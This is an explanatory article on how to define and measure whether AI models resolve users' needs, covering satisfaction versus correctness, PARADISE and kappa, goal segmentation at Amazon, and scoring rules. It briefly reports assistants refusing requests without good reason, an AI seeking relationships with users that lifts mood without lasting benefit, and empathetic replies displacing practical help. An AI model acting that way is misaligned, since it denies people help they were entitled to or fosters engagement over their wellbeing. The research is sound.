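# Defining and measuring task resolution in open-ended assistant conversations

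## What it means for a user's need to be met

Task resolution means meeting the need that brought a person to an AI assistant. Companies that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers who study them, want to know how often this happens so they can see which kinds of request go wrong and whether a new version serves people better than the old one. Resolution is easy to measure for a program that only sells train tickets, because the customer either has the right ticket or does not. It is harder to measure for a general assistant, which takes any request. Its users work out what they want as they go, and they often leave without saying whether they got it.

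Evaluators usually have only indirect evidence of whether a user's need was met: an occasional rating, the user's next message, a language model's assessment of the transcript, or sometimes a record that someone can check. These often conflict. Some of the conflict is measurement error, but much of it arises because people use "resolved" to mean different things.

### An example conversation

In an invented conversation of five turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, a user asks for a cover letter for a job application and gets one. They ask for a shorter version and get that too. Next they ask whether they can file a visa form after the job starts. The assistant confidently says they can, but the form has to reach the authorities before the first day of work. The user writes "ok thanks" and the assistant wishes them luck. In the fifth turn, the user writes that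 the job search is wearing them out, the assistant replies kindly, and the user leaves without rating anything.

Someone who read only the transcript would probably call this a success, but someone who also knew the visa rules would not. The table lists five possible meanings of "resolved" and applies each to the visa question.

| What "resolved" can mean | Who can observe it | When | The visa question |
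|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant carried out the stated request (completion) | Anyone who reads the transcript | As soon as the reply appears | Yes, it gave a direct answer |
| The help met the underlying need (resolution) | The user; others have to infer it | Often only once the user acts on the result | No, the user needed to start work lawfully |
| The user was satisfied | The user | During the exchange or just after | Apparently: "ok thanks" |
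| The result was correct | Anyone who checks it against outside evidence | Whenever somebody checks | No |
| The user was better off later | The user, and researchers who follow users over time | Weeks or months later | Probably worse off |

### Where the five meanings come apart

The stated request is what the user's words literally ask for, and the underlying need is the purpose behind it, which the user may never mention. Someone who asks an assistant to shorten a cover letter wants an interview. If the assistant cuts the one paragraph that would have caught the employer's eye, it has completed the request but made an interview less likely. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. For example, a user asking for help with a visa would rarely add that they want to stay within the rules.

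Whether a need was met is harder to judge when the user has not stated a goal. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes an underexpressed goal, which the user could state but has not, from an indeterminate one, which the user has not yet formed. Somebody who says they are tired of job hunting may want sympathy, a plan for next week, or only to have told someone. A labeler (a person other than the user who judges the conversation afterwards) can try to guess an underexpressed goal, but an indeterminate goal had not yet formed when the user sent the message, so there was nothing to guess.

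*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) used simulated users to measure how often an assistant completes a task without meeting the user's needs, or the reverse. A language model played each user from a card of needs and preferences that the assistant never saw. The researchers gave the same task to several of these users and scored the task and the needs separately. Of 4,594 coding conversations with a passing program and a needs score, 2,014 (43.8%) left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In one of them, the program worked, but the assistant wrongly explained the step that the user wanted to understand. By contrast, a conversation with a simulated traveler who wanted to postpone a choice got full marks for needs but zero for the task, because it ended with no choice on record.

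A language model played the users and another model call judged their needs, so the 43.8% figure is not an estimate for real people. Deng and colleagues also counted only needs that the user voiced during the conversation, so the visa user's wish to stay within the rules would not have entered the score.

Satisfaction is the user's favorable feeling about the exchange, and it depends on what the user has noticed. *ReIn* (2026), a paper on error recovery in conversation, reports that real users often fail to recognize an assistant's false statements. So a user would probably reply "ok thanks" to an answer about a visa whether it was right or wrong.

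*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, along with the students' notes on what they had wanted and how it went. The students rated the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet in 23.1% of them the student's note or rating indicated that they had not reached their goal. The seven conversations with a factual error averaged 3.57, compared with 2.80 for the 15 in which ChatGPT had misread the request. The researchers suspect that students caught only some of the errors. Because these groups are small and the students chose which conversations to submit, the figures are better treated as an illustration than as rates.

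Satisfaction can also understate how well a user's need was met. Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) point out in *Struggling and Success in Web Search* that people who struggle with a web search find the experience frustrating and dissatisfying even if they eventually find what they wanted.

Judging whether a result is correct requires evidence from outside the conversation. A result supported by such evidence is called a verified success, as when a program passes its tests or the database shows the refund. Without that evidence, a fluent but false answer can be counted as correct. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the limits of its evaluation for an employee assistant at Amazon. A language model that judges the visa answer may well make the same mistake about the rule as the assistant did. A correct result can also fail to meet the user's need. In one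 of the tutoring conversations in *PersonaChatBench*, a simulated student asked for hints but was given the whole setup, with only the final sum left to work out. The answer was right, but the student had wanted to do the reasoning.

Measuring whether people are better off later requires experiments. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice. But according to the trial's summary, these conversations had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. Following advice is fairly strong evidence that a user found it useful, but in this trial it did not lead to a measurable benefit.

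The kind reply in the fifth turn raises the same doubt. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI that sought a relationship with its users made them feel more positive in the moment than one that avoided it, by about 2.5 percentage points. The difference shrank over repeated sessions, and psychosocial health did not improve.

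Of the five meanings, a met need is probably what most people want when they ask for a success rate. Completion is too weak a standard, as the visa answer shows, and later benefit is too much to demand of an assistant, since an employer may turn down a good letter because another applicant had more experience. An outsider can seldom observe a met need directly, so every practical measure substitutes one or more of the other four meanings.

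### Why time and message counts cannot stand in for resolution

Time spent and messages sent are easy to count, and many websites treat them as measures of success. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success because less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. That is plausible, but users also leave quickly when they give up after one bad answer. In the example, the wrong answer probably shortened the conversation. If the assistant had replied that the form was due before the first day, the user might well have asked where to send it and how long approval takes.

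Long sessions are also ambiguous, as research on web search established before chat assistants were common. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) sampled 3,000 long sessions from Bing's logs, each with at least three different queries on one subject. Human judges labeled 40% of them as exploring (learning about an open-ended topic), 36% as struggling to find something, and 23% as a mixture. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 queries and struggling ones 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the judges called more than 75% of the exploring sessions successful and fewer than half of the struggling ones. The content of the queries did distinguish the two groups, since people who were struggling kept returning to something close to their first query, while those who were exploring moved away from it.

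Assistant conversations with more turns fail more often on average. In the student conversations that Ojewale and colleagues analyzed, 30.0% of those with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12.0% of those with a single turn. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for the rest. The researchers interpret extended interaction as a signal of difficulty. That seems right on average, but 70% of the conversations with follow-ups showed no failure, so length is a poor label for any single conversation. The type of request matters too. Students sent follow-ups in 69.2% of both the 26 writing conversations and the 26 planning conversations, but 26.9% of the writing conversations failed, compared with only 11.5% of the planning ones. One student sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and mentioned only in the written note that about a tenth of the content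 was inaccurate.

Some users want a long conversation. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) includes a user who said they just wanted to chat and continued for 41 turns. Other conversations are long for worse reasons. In the chat logs analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long.

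Return visits have a similar weakness. OpenAI tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. It may be, but people also return to things that do them no good. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some users to give up AI assistants for a while and found that doing so made them less lonely and increased their social interaction.

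### PARADISE and the known goal

Earlier dialogue systems avoided most of this because someone had written down the user's goal. In the 1990s, a typical system gave out train times over the phone, and its developers tested it by assigning people a task. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) turned this practice into a general method called *PARADISE* ("paradigm for dialogue system evaluation"). A 2021 review of the field, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, still described the method as a widely used baseline.

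The evaluator starts with a key, which is a table of the values that the user and the system must exchange. For a caller who wants an evening train from Torino to Milano, the key holds the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time, here 8 p.m. After the conversation, the evaluator fills in the same table with the values that the two sides actually conveyed and compares it with the key. At this stage, the evaluator does not consider how they exchanged the values. One sample dialogue takes 23 utterances because the system confirms every item, and another takes 10, but both get full marks for the task because they match the key.

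To allow for lucky matches, Walker and colleagues scored task success with kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and negative values are possible. In their worked example, which uses hypothetical data, two systems each handle 100 calls with four values per call. System A conveys the right value 79.5% of the time and system B 59%. Chance agreement, which they computed from how often each value occurs in the keys, is 7.9%. System A's kappa is therefore (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777, and system B's is 0.555.

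Task success is only half of the method. The other half is cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs, where a repair is an utterance spent on clearing up a misunderstanding. The evaluator surveys users about their satisfaction and fits a linear regression to find how much weight success and each cost should carry:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the i-th cost, α and wᵢ are the weights from the regression, and N rescales each quantity by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a second hypothetical example, with 16 users, kappa gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get 0.78. System B then scores higher, at 0.44 against −0.44, even though it still gets fewer values right (the difference falls just short of significance). When performance is judged by user satisfaction, a less accurate system can score higher because it is less tiresome to talk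 to. That may be tolerable in a system that gives train times, but it is a poor trade-off in one that explains visa rules.

The method fails at the first step when nobody wrote the goal down, because without an assigned task there is no key to compare the conversation with, and so no kappa. An evaluator who had known that the visa question was coming could have written "file before the first day" in the table. For the cover letter, it is hard to think of values that would separate a good letter from a bad one, and for the remark about the job search there are none. Walker and colleagues conceded that their success measure gives no credit for helpful information the user did not ask for, so a warning about the visa deadline in the first turn would have earned none.

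Satisfaction surveys still work without an answer key, but they have the weaknesses of satisfaction as a measure. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE's fitted formula could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users.

Current benchmarks have relaxed the assumption but still rely on it. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a simulated shopper's goal is hidden from the assistant and changes partway through, and the score depends on whether the purchase fits the goal at the time of purchase. This is much closer to how people behave, but the researchers still have a written goal at every moment, which nobody has for a real conversation.

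### Kappa, sensitivity and specificity

Without an answer key, the evaluator has to rely on judges, and kappa is still useful for comparing one judge with another. Suppose two labelers read the same 100 conversations, each call 80 of them successes, and agree on 84. If each had assigned 80 successes at random, they would agree on about 68, because both would call a conversation a success 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and a failure 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. The labelers agree less on failures than on successes, since each found 20 failures and only 12 were the same conversations.

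No value of kappa is good enough for every purpose, partly because kappa depends on how common each label is. For comparison, the judges of the Bing sessions reached 0.59 on whether a person was exploring or struggling and 0.62 on whether the session succeeded. Labelers can also agree perfectly and still be wrong, as two would if they both believed the visa answer.

When the judge is an outcome classifier, a model that reads a conversation and labels it as succeeded or failed, two more numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of successful conversations that it labels as succeeded, and specificity is the share of failed conversations that it labels as failed. If 800 of 1,000 conversations succeeded, a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% correctly labels 760 successes and 120 failures, and mislabels the other 80 failures as successes. Its reported success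 rate is 84%, close to the true rate of 80%, even though it missed 40% of the failures. A classifier that labeled every conversation as succeeded would be right 80% of the time, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

Both numbers depend on which of the five meanings the evaluator uses to decide whether a conversation "truly" succeeded. If a classifier labels the visa exchange a success, the label is correct when the reference is the user's satisfaction but wrong when it is the visa rules.

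## Splitting a conversation into goals and scoring each one

After defining "resolved", an evaluator still has to decide whether to apply it to turns, goals or whole conversations. In the example conversation, the fifth turn is excluded because a remark about being worn out has no clear end state. Three of the remaining four turns got an adequate reply, so the score by turn is 75%. Those four turns served two goals, a cover letter and an answer about the visa form, and the assistant met one of them, so the score by goal is 50%. The score by conversation is 0%, because the only conversation left a goal unmet.

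The same thing happens on a larger scale. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine AI models on 2,620 simulated dialogues, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. Language models played the users and judged the results. The best model resolved 69.6% of the individual requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of the dialogues, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure. If success on each request had been independent, the model would have resolved all three in at most 34% of the dialogues (0.696³), so its failures were somewhat concentrated in the same dialogues.

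### What each unit hides

The smallest unit is a single message. Many evaluations replay isolated prompts to a model and grade the answers, which loses whatever the user said before. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 670 commercial and 7,463 public conversations. The last message held a median of about 36% of the distinct content words the user had written, roughly what its short length alone would predict. Stronger evidence is that in 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the public ones, an earlier message contained a detail, such as a budget or a location, that the last message left out. A grader who sees only "Which one would you pick?" cannot tell whether the answer fits a budget the user gave earlier.

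A turn also includes the assistant's reply, but scoring turns separately misses problems that only show up across them. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how AI agents that deal with businesses' customers are evaluated at Meta. Each reply can look fine by itself even when the agent asks for an order number the customer has already given, contradicts an earlier promise, or fails to notice that the customer keeps repeating a question.

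Judges may also find single turns hard to label. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models support people in crisis, clinicians agreed about the final turn of a conversation with a kappa of 0.64. When they labeled each turn of the same conversations, kappa was about 0.03, barely above chance. The researchers withdrew an analysis that depended on the turn-by-turn labels.

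Luo and Gao label whole conversations instead. They ask whether the agent completed every valid task and assign each conversation to one of seven end states. Two of these are full and partial resolution, and two more cover unfinished or invalid conversations that the agent handled well. The other three are failures caused by the model, by necessary information the business had not supplied, or by both. Labeling the whole conversation catches problems that span several turns, but a single label cannot show which of several goals failed.

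Some evaluations consider only one goal. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chatbot use over time, prompts its judge to identify the conversation's "main task". In the example, that would probably be the cover letter, so the visa error would not affect the result.

A conversation can also be too small a unit. In *Conversations in Space* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot use, one participant usually stayed in "one long thread", while others split a task over several chats. The same project might therefore produce one conversation from one person and six from another. The project is probably closest to what the user cares about, but the evaluator has to work out which chats belong to it, and the outcome may take weeks to appear.

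Using the goal as the unit avoids most of these problems. It keeps a clarification with the request it belongs to, and it separates the letter from the visa. However, transcripts do not mark where goals begin and end, so the success rate depends on where somebody draws the boundaries.

### How Amazon segments and scores goals

Piskala and colleagues developed a method for this at Amazon, where an assistant called AIDA answers employees' questions about personnel policy, IT and expenses and can carry out tasks such as requesting leave. A language model first labels each turn "yes" if it starts a new goal or "no" if it continues or clarifies the previous question. The first turn is always a "yes". Each goal runs from one "yes" to the turn before the next. The first four turns of the example would probably be labeled yes, no, yes, no, which makes two goals.

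The model also labels each turn a success or a failure. Its instructions tell it to consider both the reply and what the user wrote next. A goal succeeds only if all its turns do, and the goal success rate is

goal success rate = (goals in which every turn succeeded / all goals) × 100%

Three models label each conversation separately, and Piskala and colleagues accept a label when at least two of them agree. If all three disagree, people decide using written guidelines. But the new-goal and success labels have only two possible values, so at least two models always agree on them for any single turn. All three can disagree only about the cause of a failure. If just one model labels an answer as wrong, the turn still counts as a success and nobody reviews it.

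The method assigns each failure one of seven causes: the assistant misunderstood the request, refused without good reason, found the wrong documents, found no documents, hit a technical error, or sent the question to the wrong department's system, or the request was outside its scope. When several turns in a goal fail, the method gives the goal the cause of the earliest failure, on the assumption that the first breakdown did the most damage.

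In a sample of 1,915 goals, 1,488 succeeded (77.7%). Of the 427 failures, 164 occurred because AIDA found no relevant documents, 116 because it misunderstood the request and 70 because it found the wrong documents. This breakdown is arguably more useful to a developer than the success rate, since it suggests that better search could prevent up to 234 of the failures (55%). Piskala and colleagues deliberately oversampled long sessions, which fail more often, so the success rate for all of AIDA's conversations may have been higher.

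Human reviewers working from the same guidelines agreed with the models' labels in about 75% of cases. They disputed a goal boundary or the quality of a turn in 13% of conversations and the cause of a failure in 17%, with some overlap. Piskala and colleagues do not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If the reviewers and the models each labeled 78% of goals as successes, they would agree on that label about 66% of the time by chance.

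AIDA improved over time, but the paper is inconsistent about how fast. The abstract gives a rise from 63% to 79% over six months, the results section gives a rise from 64% in February to 78% by April, and the graph runs from October 2024 to May 2025. None of these figures is therefore safe to quote as a rate of improvement.

The formula gives every goal the same weight, so a conversation with four goals counts four times as much as a conversation with one. Suppose one conversation has a single goal, which succeeds, and another has four, which all fail. The goal success rate is 20%, but it would be 50% if each conversation counted equally.

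In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) measured what people use Bing Copilot for, giving each conversation equal weight. They used a language model to match each conversation with items from a standard list of work activities, and found about three per conversation on the user's side. They then divided the conversation's weight equally among its activities. The activities don't get separate outcomes, however, because Microsoft's completion classifier labels the conversation as a whole. If a conversation produced a good letter and a wrong visa answer, both activities would get the same label.

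### Three scoring rules

Piskala and colleagues mention two alternatives to Amazon's strict rule. An evaluator can look only at how the goal ended, or give partial credit for the share of turns that succeeded. The table applies all three rules to the letter and the visa question. The result also depends on whether the first draft of the letter, which the user asked to have shortened, counts as a success.

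| Rule | If the first draft counts as a success | If the first draft counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn must succeed | Letter 1, visa 0: 50% | Letter 0, visa 0: 0% |
| Only the final state counts | Letter 1, visa 0: 50% | Letter 1, visa 0: 50% |
| Partial credit by turns | Letter 1, visa ½: 75% | Letter ½, visa ½: 50% |

The same four turns produce rates from 0% to 75%. All of these figures assume a judge who knows the visa rule.

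A good final turn can leave a goal in a bad final state. At the end of the visa goal, the assistant wishes the user luck, which is a good reply to "ok thanks", but the user still has the wrong deadline. A judge who graded only that reply would pass the goal. Giving partial credit by turns has a related flaw, since it awards the visa goal half a point for a polite goodbye.

Other forms of partial credit avoid that flaw. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with simulated users, gives nothing unless the finished program passes all its tests, and then reduces the score for each turn used:

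score = (K + 1 − k) / K

Here K is the number of turns allowed and k is the number used. A turn that changes no code counts as half a turn. With five turns allowed, success on the first turn scores 1 and success on the third scores 0.6. This is a reasonable compromise between the strict rule and scoring the final state, although the size of the penalty depends on K, which the evaluator chooses.

Credit for unfinished work is harder to interpret. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents with simulated customers who changed goals partway through. On these tasks, a pass-or-fail score often fell to zero, while a weighted score for correct actions, compliance with policy and communication stayed between 40% and 60%. The weighted score helps developers see which agents came close, but it is a misleading estimate of how many customers got what they wanted,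 because an agent can earn partial credit on a refund request without issuing the refund.

People may judge conversations largely by how they end. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than success in earlier turns. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) found a similar pattern among crowdworkers and suggested that they may remember the latest turns best. If so, the pattern reflects memory more than whether the user's need was met.

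A more lenient rule gives credit for anything the assistant got right at any point. When *DistressBench* tested this rule instead of grading the final turn, a further 13.5% of its criteria counted as met, and agreement with clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61. But the clinicians had been told to grade the final turn, so the drop does not show that the final turn is the right thing to grade.

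### Should a goal fail if the user had to rephrase?

Under Amazon's rule, a goal fails if the user gets the right answer only after asking again. One reason to accept this rule is that asking again takes time and patience, and the research on web search found that people who struggle are often dissatisfied even when they succeed.

A better reason, in practice, is that the final state depends partly on how persistent users are. Suppose 100 people get the same useless first reply, 60 rephrase and succeed, and 40 leave. The final-state rate is 60% and the strict rate is zero. If the next 100 people get the same reply but are more patient, and 80 of them rephrase and succeed, the strict rate stays at zero but the final-state rate rises to 80%, even though the assistant has not improved.

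The main objection to a strict rate is that the 60 people did get what they needed, which is what resolution means. The strict rate instead measures how often the assistant got everything right along the way.

The strict rule also makes longer goals fail more often, even when their turns are no harder. If each turn independently succeeds 90% of the time, a one-turn goal succeeds 90% of the time, a three-turn goal 73%, and a five-turn goal 59%. In the AIDA study, only 66% of goals with two or more turns succeeded, and Piskala and colleagues conclude that complex conversations carry a higher risk of failure. That may be true, but the 66% figure does not establish it. If turns succeed independently, 66% implies a success rate of at least 81% per turn, because 0.81² is about 0.66. This is higher than the overall goal success rate of 77.7%, so the later turns may have been no harder than the first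 ones.

Another difficulty is that follow-up messages often don't try to fix an earlier answer. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 conversations from 1,058 recruited participants. A language model compared each user message with the one before and labeled 57.0% of all user messages as extending the previous task, 12.5% as new requests and only 2.9% as new attempts at the same thing.

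*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a different scheme on WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. It classified 40.4% of user messages as new requests, 26.5% as re-attempts with feedback and 4.8% as re-attempts without feedback, for a re-attempt total of 31.3%. The two datasets involved different people and assistants, which must explain some of the gap between 2.9% and 31.3%. But the WildChat scheme also had no category for building on a good answer, so a request to shorten a draft the user liked would probably have counted as a re-attempt.

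It seems fair to fail a reply only if it was wrong given what the user had said by then. If a user asks for a cover letter and later wants a shorter one, the first letter probably shouldn't count as a failure unless the original request implied a length. An evaluator who applies this rule can report both a strict rate and a final-state rate. If 70 of 100 goals succeed without a bad reply, 15 succeed after one and 15 never succeed, the strict rate is 70% and the final-state rate is 85%. The final-state rate is the better estimate of resolution, and the 15-point difference is the share of goals that succeeded only after users dealt with a bad reply.

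### Goals that overlap, change or resume

If the judge puts the boundaries between goals in the wrong place, the strict rate changes even if every turn has the correct label. Suppose both drafts of the letter count as successes. If the judge treats the letter and the visa as one goal, "applying for a job", the rate is 0 out of 1. If it treats them as two goals, the rate is 1 out of 2, and if it also counts the request for a shorter letter as a separate goal, the rate is 2 out of 3.

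In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models detect changes of topic in a conversation. They joined the openings of unrelated conversations, so they knew exactly where the topic changed. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged changes that were real with the share of real changes that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97 on factual questions and answers but only 0.76 on personal chats, and most models did worse when the change came later in the conversation. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but real users seldom change the subject as abruptly as these joined conversations do.

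Interleaved goals are harder to separate. Suppose the user returned to the letter after the visa question and asked to add a start date. Amazon's prompt has the models compare adjacent user turns, so they would probably label this a new goal and the letter would count twice. Piskala and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the turns for each goal are consecutive, and suggest representing goals as a graph in future work.

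*OnGoal* (2025) is a chat interface that keeps a running list of the user's goals. A language model extracts goals from each message, merges similar ones and checks every reply against the list, so a goal can be picked up again after an interruption. But *OnGoal* counts any question, request, offer or suggestion as a goal. "Make it shorter" might therefore become a separate goal, and the denominator of the success rate would depend on how readily the model merges goals.

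Goals also change as users learn. The evaluator then has to know which requirements still apply, which language models often get wrong. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user working out the cost of a purchase asks for four bags, suggests two instead, and then either confirms or drops the change. The correct total is $150 if the user confirms the change and $300 if the user drops it.

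Across 414 tasks, eight models averaged 55.4% accuracy when the user suggested no change, 49.9% when the user suggested a change and confirmed it, and 47.4% when the user suggested one and then dropped it. Much of the loss came from the extra conversation, since harmless clarifications alone lowered accuracy to 51.0%. Chen and colleagues tested models as assistants, but a model judging transcripts has to read the same kind of exchange and may well treat a dropped suggestion as a requirement too.

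Tannenbaum points out that, with real users, we cannot tell from a transcript whether a new requirement was in the user's mind all along, came from something in the reply, or reflects a change of preference. A workable approach is to judge each reply against what the user had said by then, and the final state against what they still wanted at the end. Some goals should be dropped. For example, if the user learned that their job required no visa form and moved on, it would be odd to record the form as an unmet need.

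Goals that people resume another day are the most likely to be miscounted. A session with AIDA ends at a timeout or when the user leaves, so an expense claim begun on Monday and finished on Tuesday becomes two goals. A judge who sees only the later session may also be unable to tell what the user wanted. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes a request for papers that refers only to the user's "research theme", which earlier sessions had established. Claude Opus 4.6 remembered the theme and completed much of the task within three turns, while Kimi K2.5 repeatedly waited for the user to explain it again. Jin, Li and colleagues let participants spread a task over several conversations and asked them afterwards what they had completed, but an evaluator with ordinary logs cannot ask the users.

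Splitting a goal in this way also changes the score when a user rephrases a request. If a user gets a bad reply, asks again in the same chat and gets a good one, that is one goal, which fails under the strict rule and succeeds under the final-state rule. If the user asks again in a new chat, it counts as one failure and one success under both rules. A redesign that encouraged people to start new chats could therefore raise the strict rate for these users from 0% to 50%, or lower their final-state rate from 100% to 50%, even though they got the same answers.

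## Scoring conversations that have no clear end

The scores for the example conversation left out its fifth turn, in which the user says the job search is wearing them out. Leaving out one turn does little harm, but an evaluator with thousands of conversations needs a rule for such turns. People greet an assistant to see what it does, talk about how they feel, explore a subject, ask for advice they will only act on next month, and revise a poem until they decide to stop. Some of these users have no goal, and others have one but the transcript doesn't show when the assistant met it.

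### Greetings and idle chat

Suppose a user writes "Hi", the assistant asks how it can help, and the user leaves. The conversation could count as a success, since a friendly reply is arguably all that a greeting calls for, or as a failure, since the user left with nothing. The transcript would look the same whether the user was only curious or had a question and decided not to ask it, so it can't be used to tell which score is right. Longer idle chat provides a little more evidence, such as whether the user joined in a joke or complained that the replies were dull.

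Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) ran into this problem when checking the completion labels in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, their study of chatbot use over time. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarize the user's main task in each conversation and label it completed, partially completed or not completed. "Not completed" meant the chatbot had made no substantive progress on the task. The prompt offered no label for conversations without a task, such as "Hi", so the model had to label them with one of the same three categories.

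To test the model's labels, the two researchers each went through 300 public WildChat conversations without seeing those labels. They drew equal numbers from the model's three categories because the model rarely labeled a conversation anything but completed. They could skip conversations that were not in English, and both labeled 254. They agreed on 62% of these, a kappa of 0.25. One researcher called 138 completed and the other called 211 completed. In more than half of their 97 disagreements, the stricter researcher called the conversation not completed and the more lenient one called it completed. Most of these conversations had no concrete task.

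The model agreed with the stricter researcher on 52% of conversations (kappa 0.29) and with the more lenient one on 39% (kappa 0.12). These percentages come from a sample in which the rare labels were as common as the usual one. After adjusting for how often the model uses each label, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement across WildChat would be 72% with the stricter researcher and 81% with the lenient one. Agreement with the lenient researcher becomes higher because that researcher accepted 79 of the 83 conversations that the model had labeled completed, and the model gives that label to most of WildChat.

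The adjusted figures suggest that the model's success labels are more reliable than its failure labels. The stricter researcher agreed with 55 of 93 "not completed" labels, and the lenient one agreed with only 13 of 98. If a developer collected these conversations as failures to fix, many would turn out to have no problem.

Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that, apart from simple errors, the classifier was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task that anyone could complete. They therefore treat the completion rate as a proxy for how concrete people's tasks are. This changes how to read one of their main results, that people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days completed more of their tasks. Completion rates for the most and least active users differed by 12.8 percentage points for open-ended discovery (chatting out of curiosity or exploring without a specific aim), but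 by only 4.6 points for generating text. Frequent users may have received better help, or they may have asked for things more clearly.

Concreteness does not fully explain completion rates, however. Among the least active WildChat users, the model labeled 94.4% of text-generation conversations completed and 70.0% of open-ended ones, as one would expect. But the rate was lowest, at 62.4%, for people who wanted to go to a particular website, a very concrete task, presumably because the chatbot could not take them there.

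### Emotional talk, with or without a request

Someone who talks about their feelings may want to be heard, to calm down, or to get help with the underlying problem. A transcript can show whether the reply responded to what the user said, and users sometimes write that it helped, but the transcript can't show how they feel the next day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* showed that even a better mood at the end of a chat is weak evidence of lasting benefit.

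Conversations that contain only emotional talk seem to be rare. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model sorted the conversations by whether the user was asking for information, getting something done, or expressing feelings or reflections. One of the researchers then read 400 conversations from the expressive group and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. For example, one user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there.

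The expressive label was also unreliable. A researcher labeled 194 conversations by hand and judged only 35% of those the model had called expressive to be mainly expressive. The model did find 78% of the conversations that the researcher judged mainly expressive. By the end of the period, the model labeled roughly a fifth of conversations expressive. If its error rates were the same throughout, the true share would be about 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78). An evaluator who used such a label to exclude emotional conversations would mostly exclude questions and tasks.

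When a user is upset and also needs practical help, a kind reply can make it hard to notice that the help is missing. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this goal displacement and built a benchmark to measure it. In their example, someone has just lost their job, has two months of savings, and asks what to do first. A useful reply tells them to file for unemployment that day, work out their monthly spending and check their health insurance. A displaced reply tells them to take time to process the news and reach out to friends, and omits or buries the practical steps.

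The researchers wrote 230 scenarios in areas such as health, money, work and relationships. They varied whether the user was distressed and whether there was a hard constraint, meaning a fact that rules out the obvious answer. For instance, a user with $12,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. Eighteen models each replied once to every scenario. A few generations failed, leaving 4,134 replies to score.

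| Scenario | Number | What a good reply does | Failure rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint, no distress | 65 | Names the constraint and redirects the user | 0–52.3% |
| Constraint and distress | 65 | Acknowledges the feeling and solves the practical problem | 0–53.8% |
| Distress, no constraint | 35 | Offers the empathy the user asked for | 0–41.9% |
| Neither | 65 | Answers the question | 0–7.7% |

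Ariel and Laban scored each reply from 0 to 3 on three scales and did not average across them. Goal fidelity is how far the reply advances what the user asked for. A reply that only says "consult a professional" scores 1, except in an emergency, when telling the user to get help at once is the right answer and scores 3. Feasibility acknowledgment is whether the advice takes the hard constraint into account. Displacement severity is the extent to which comfort has replaced substance. To judge it, they mentally removed every sentence that only comforts or encourages. The reply scores 0 or 1 if what remains is a complete answer, 2 if it is thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left. A reply counts as displaced if the two researchers' average score on this scale is at least 2.

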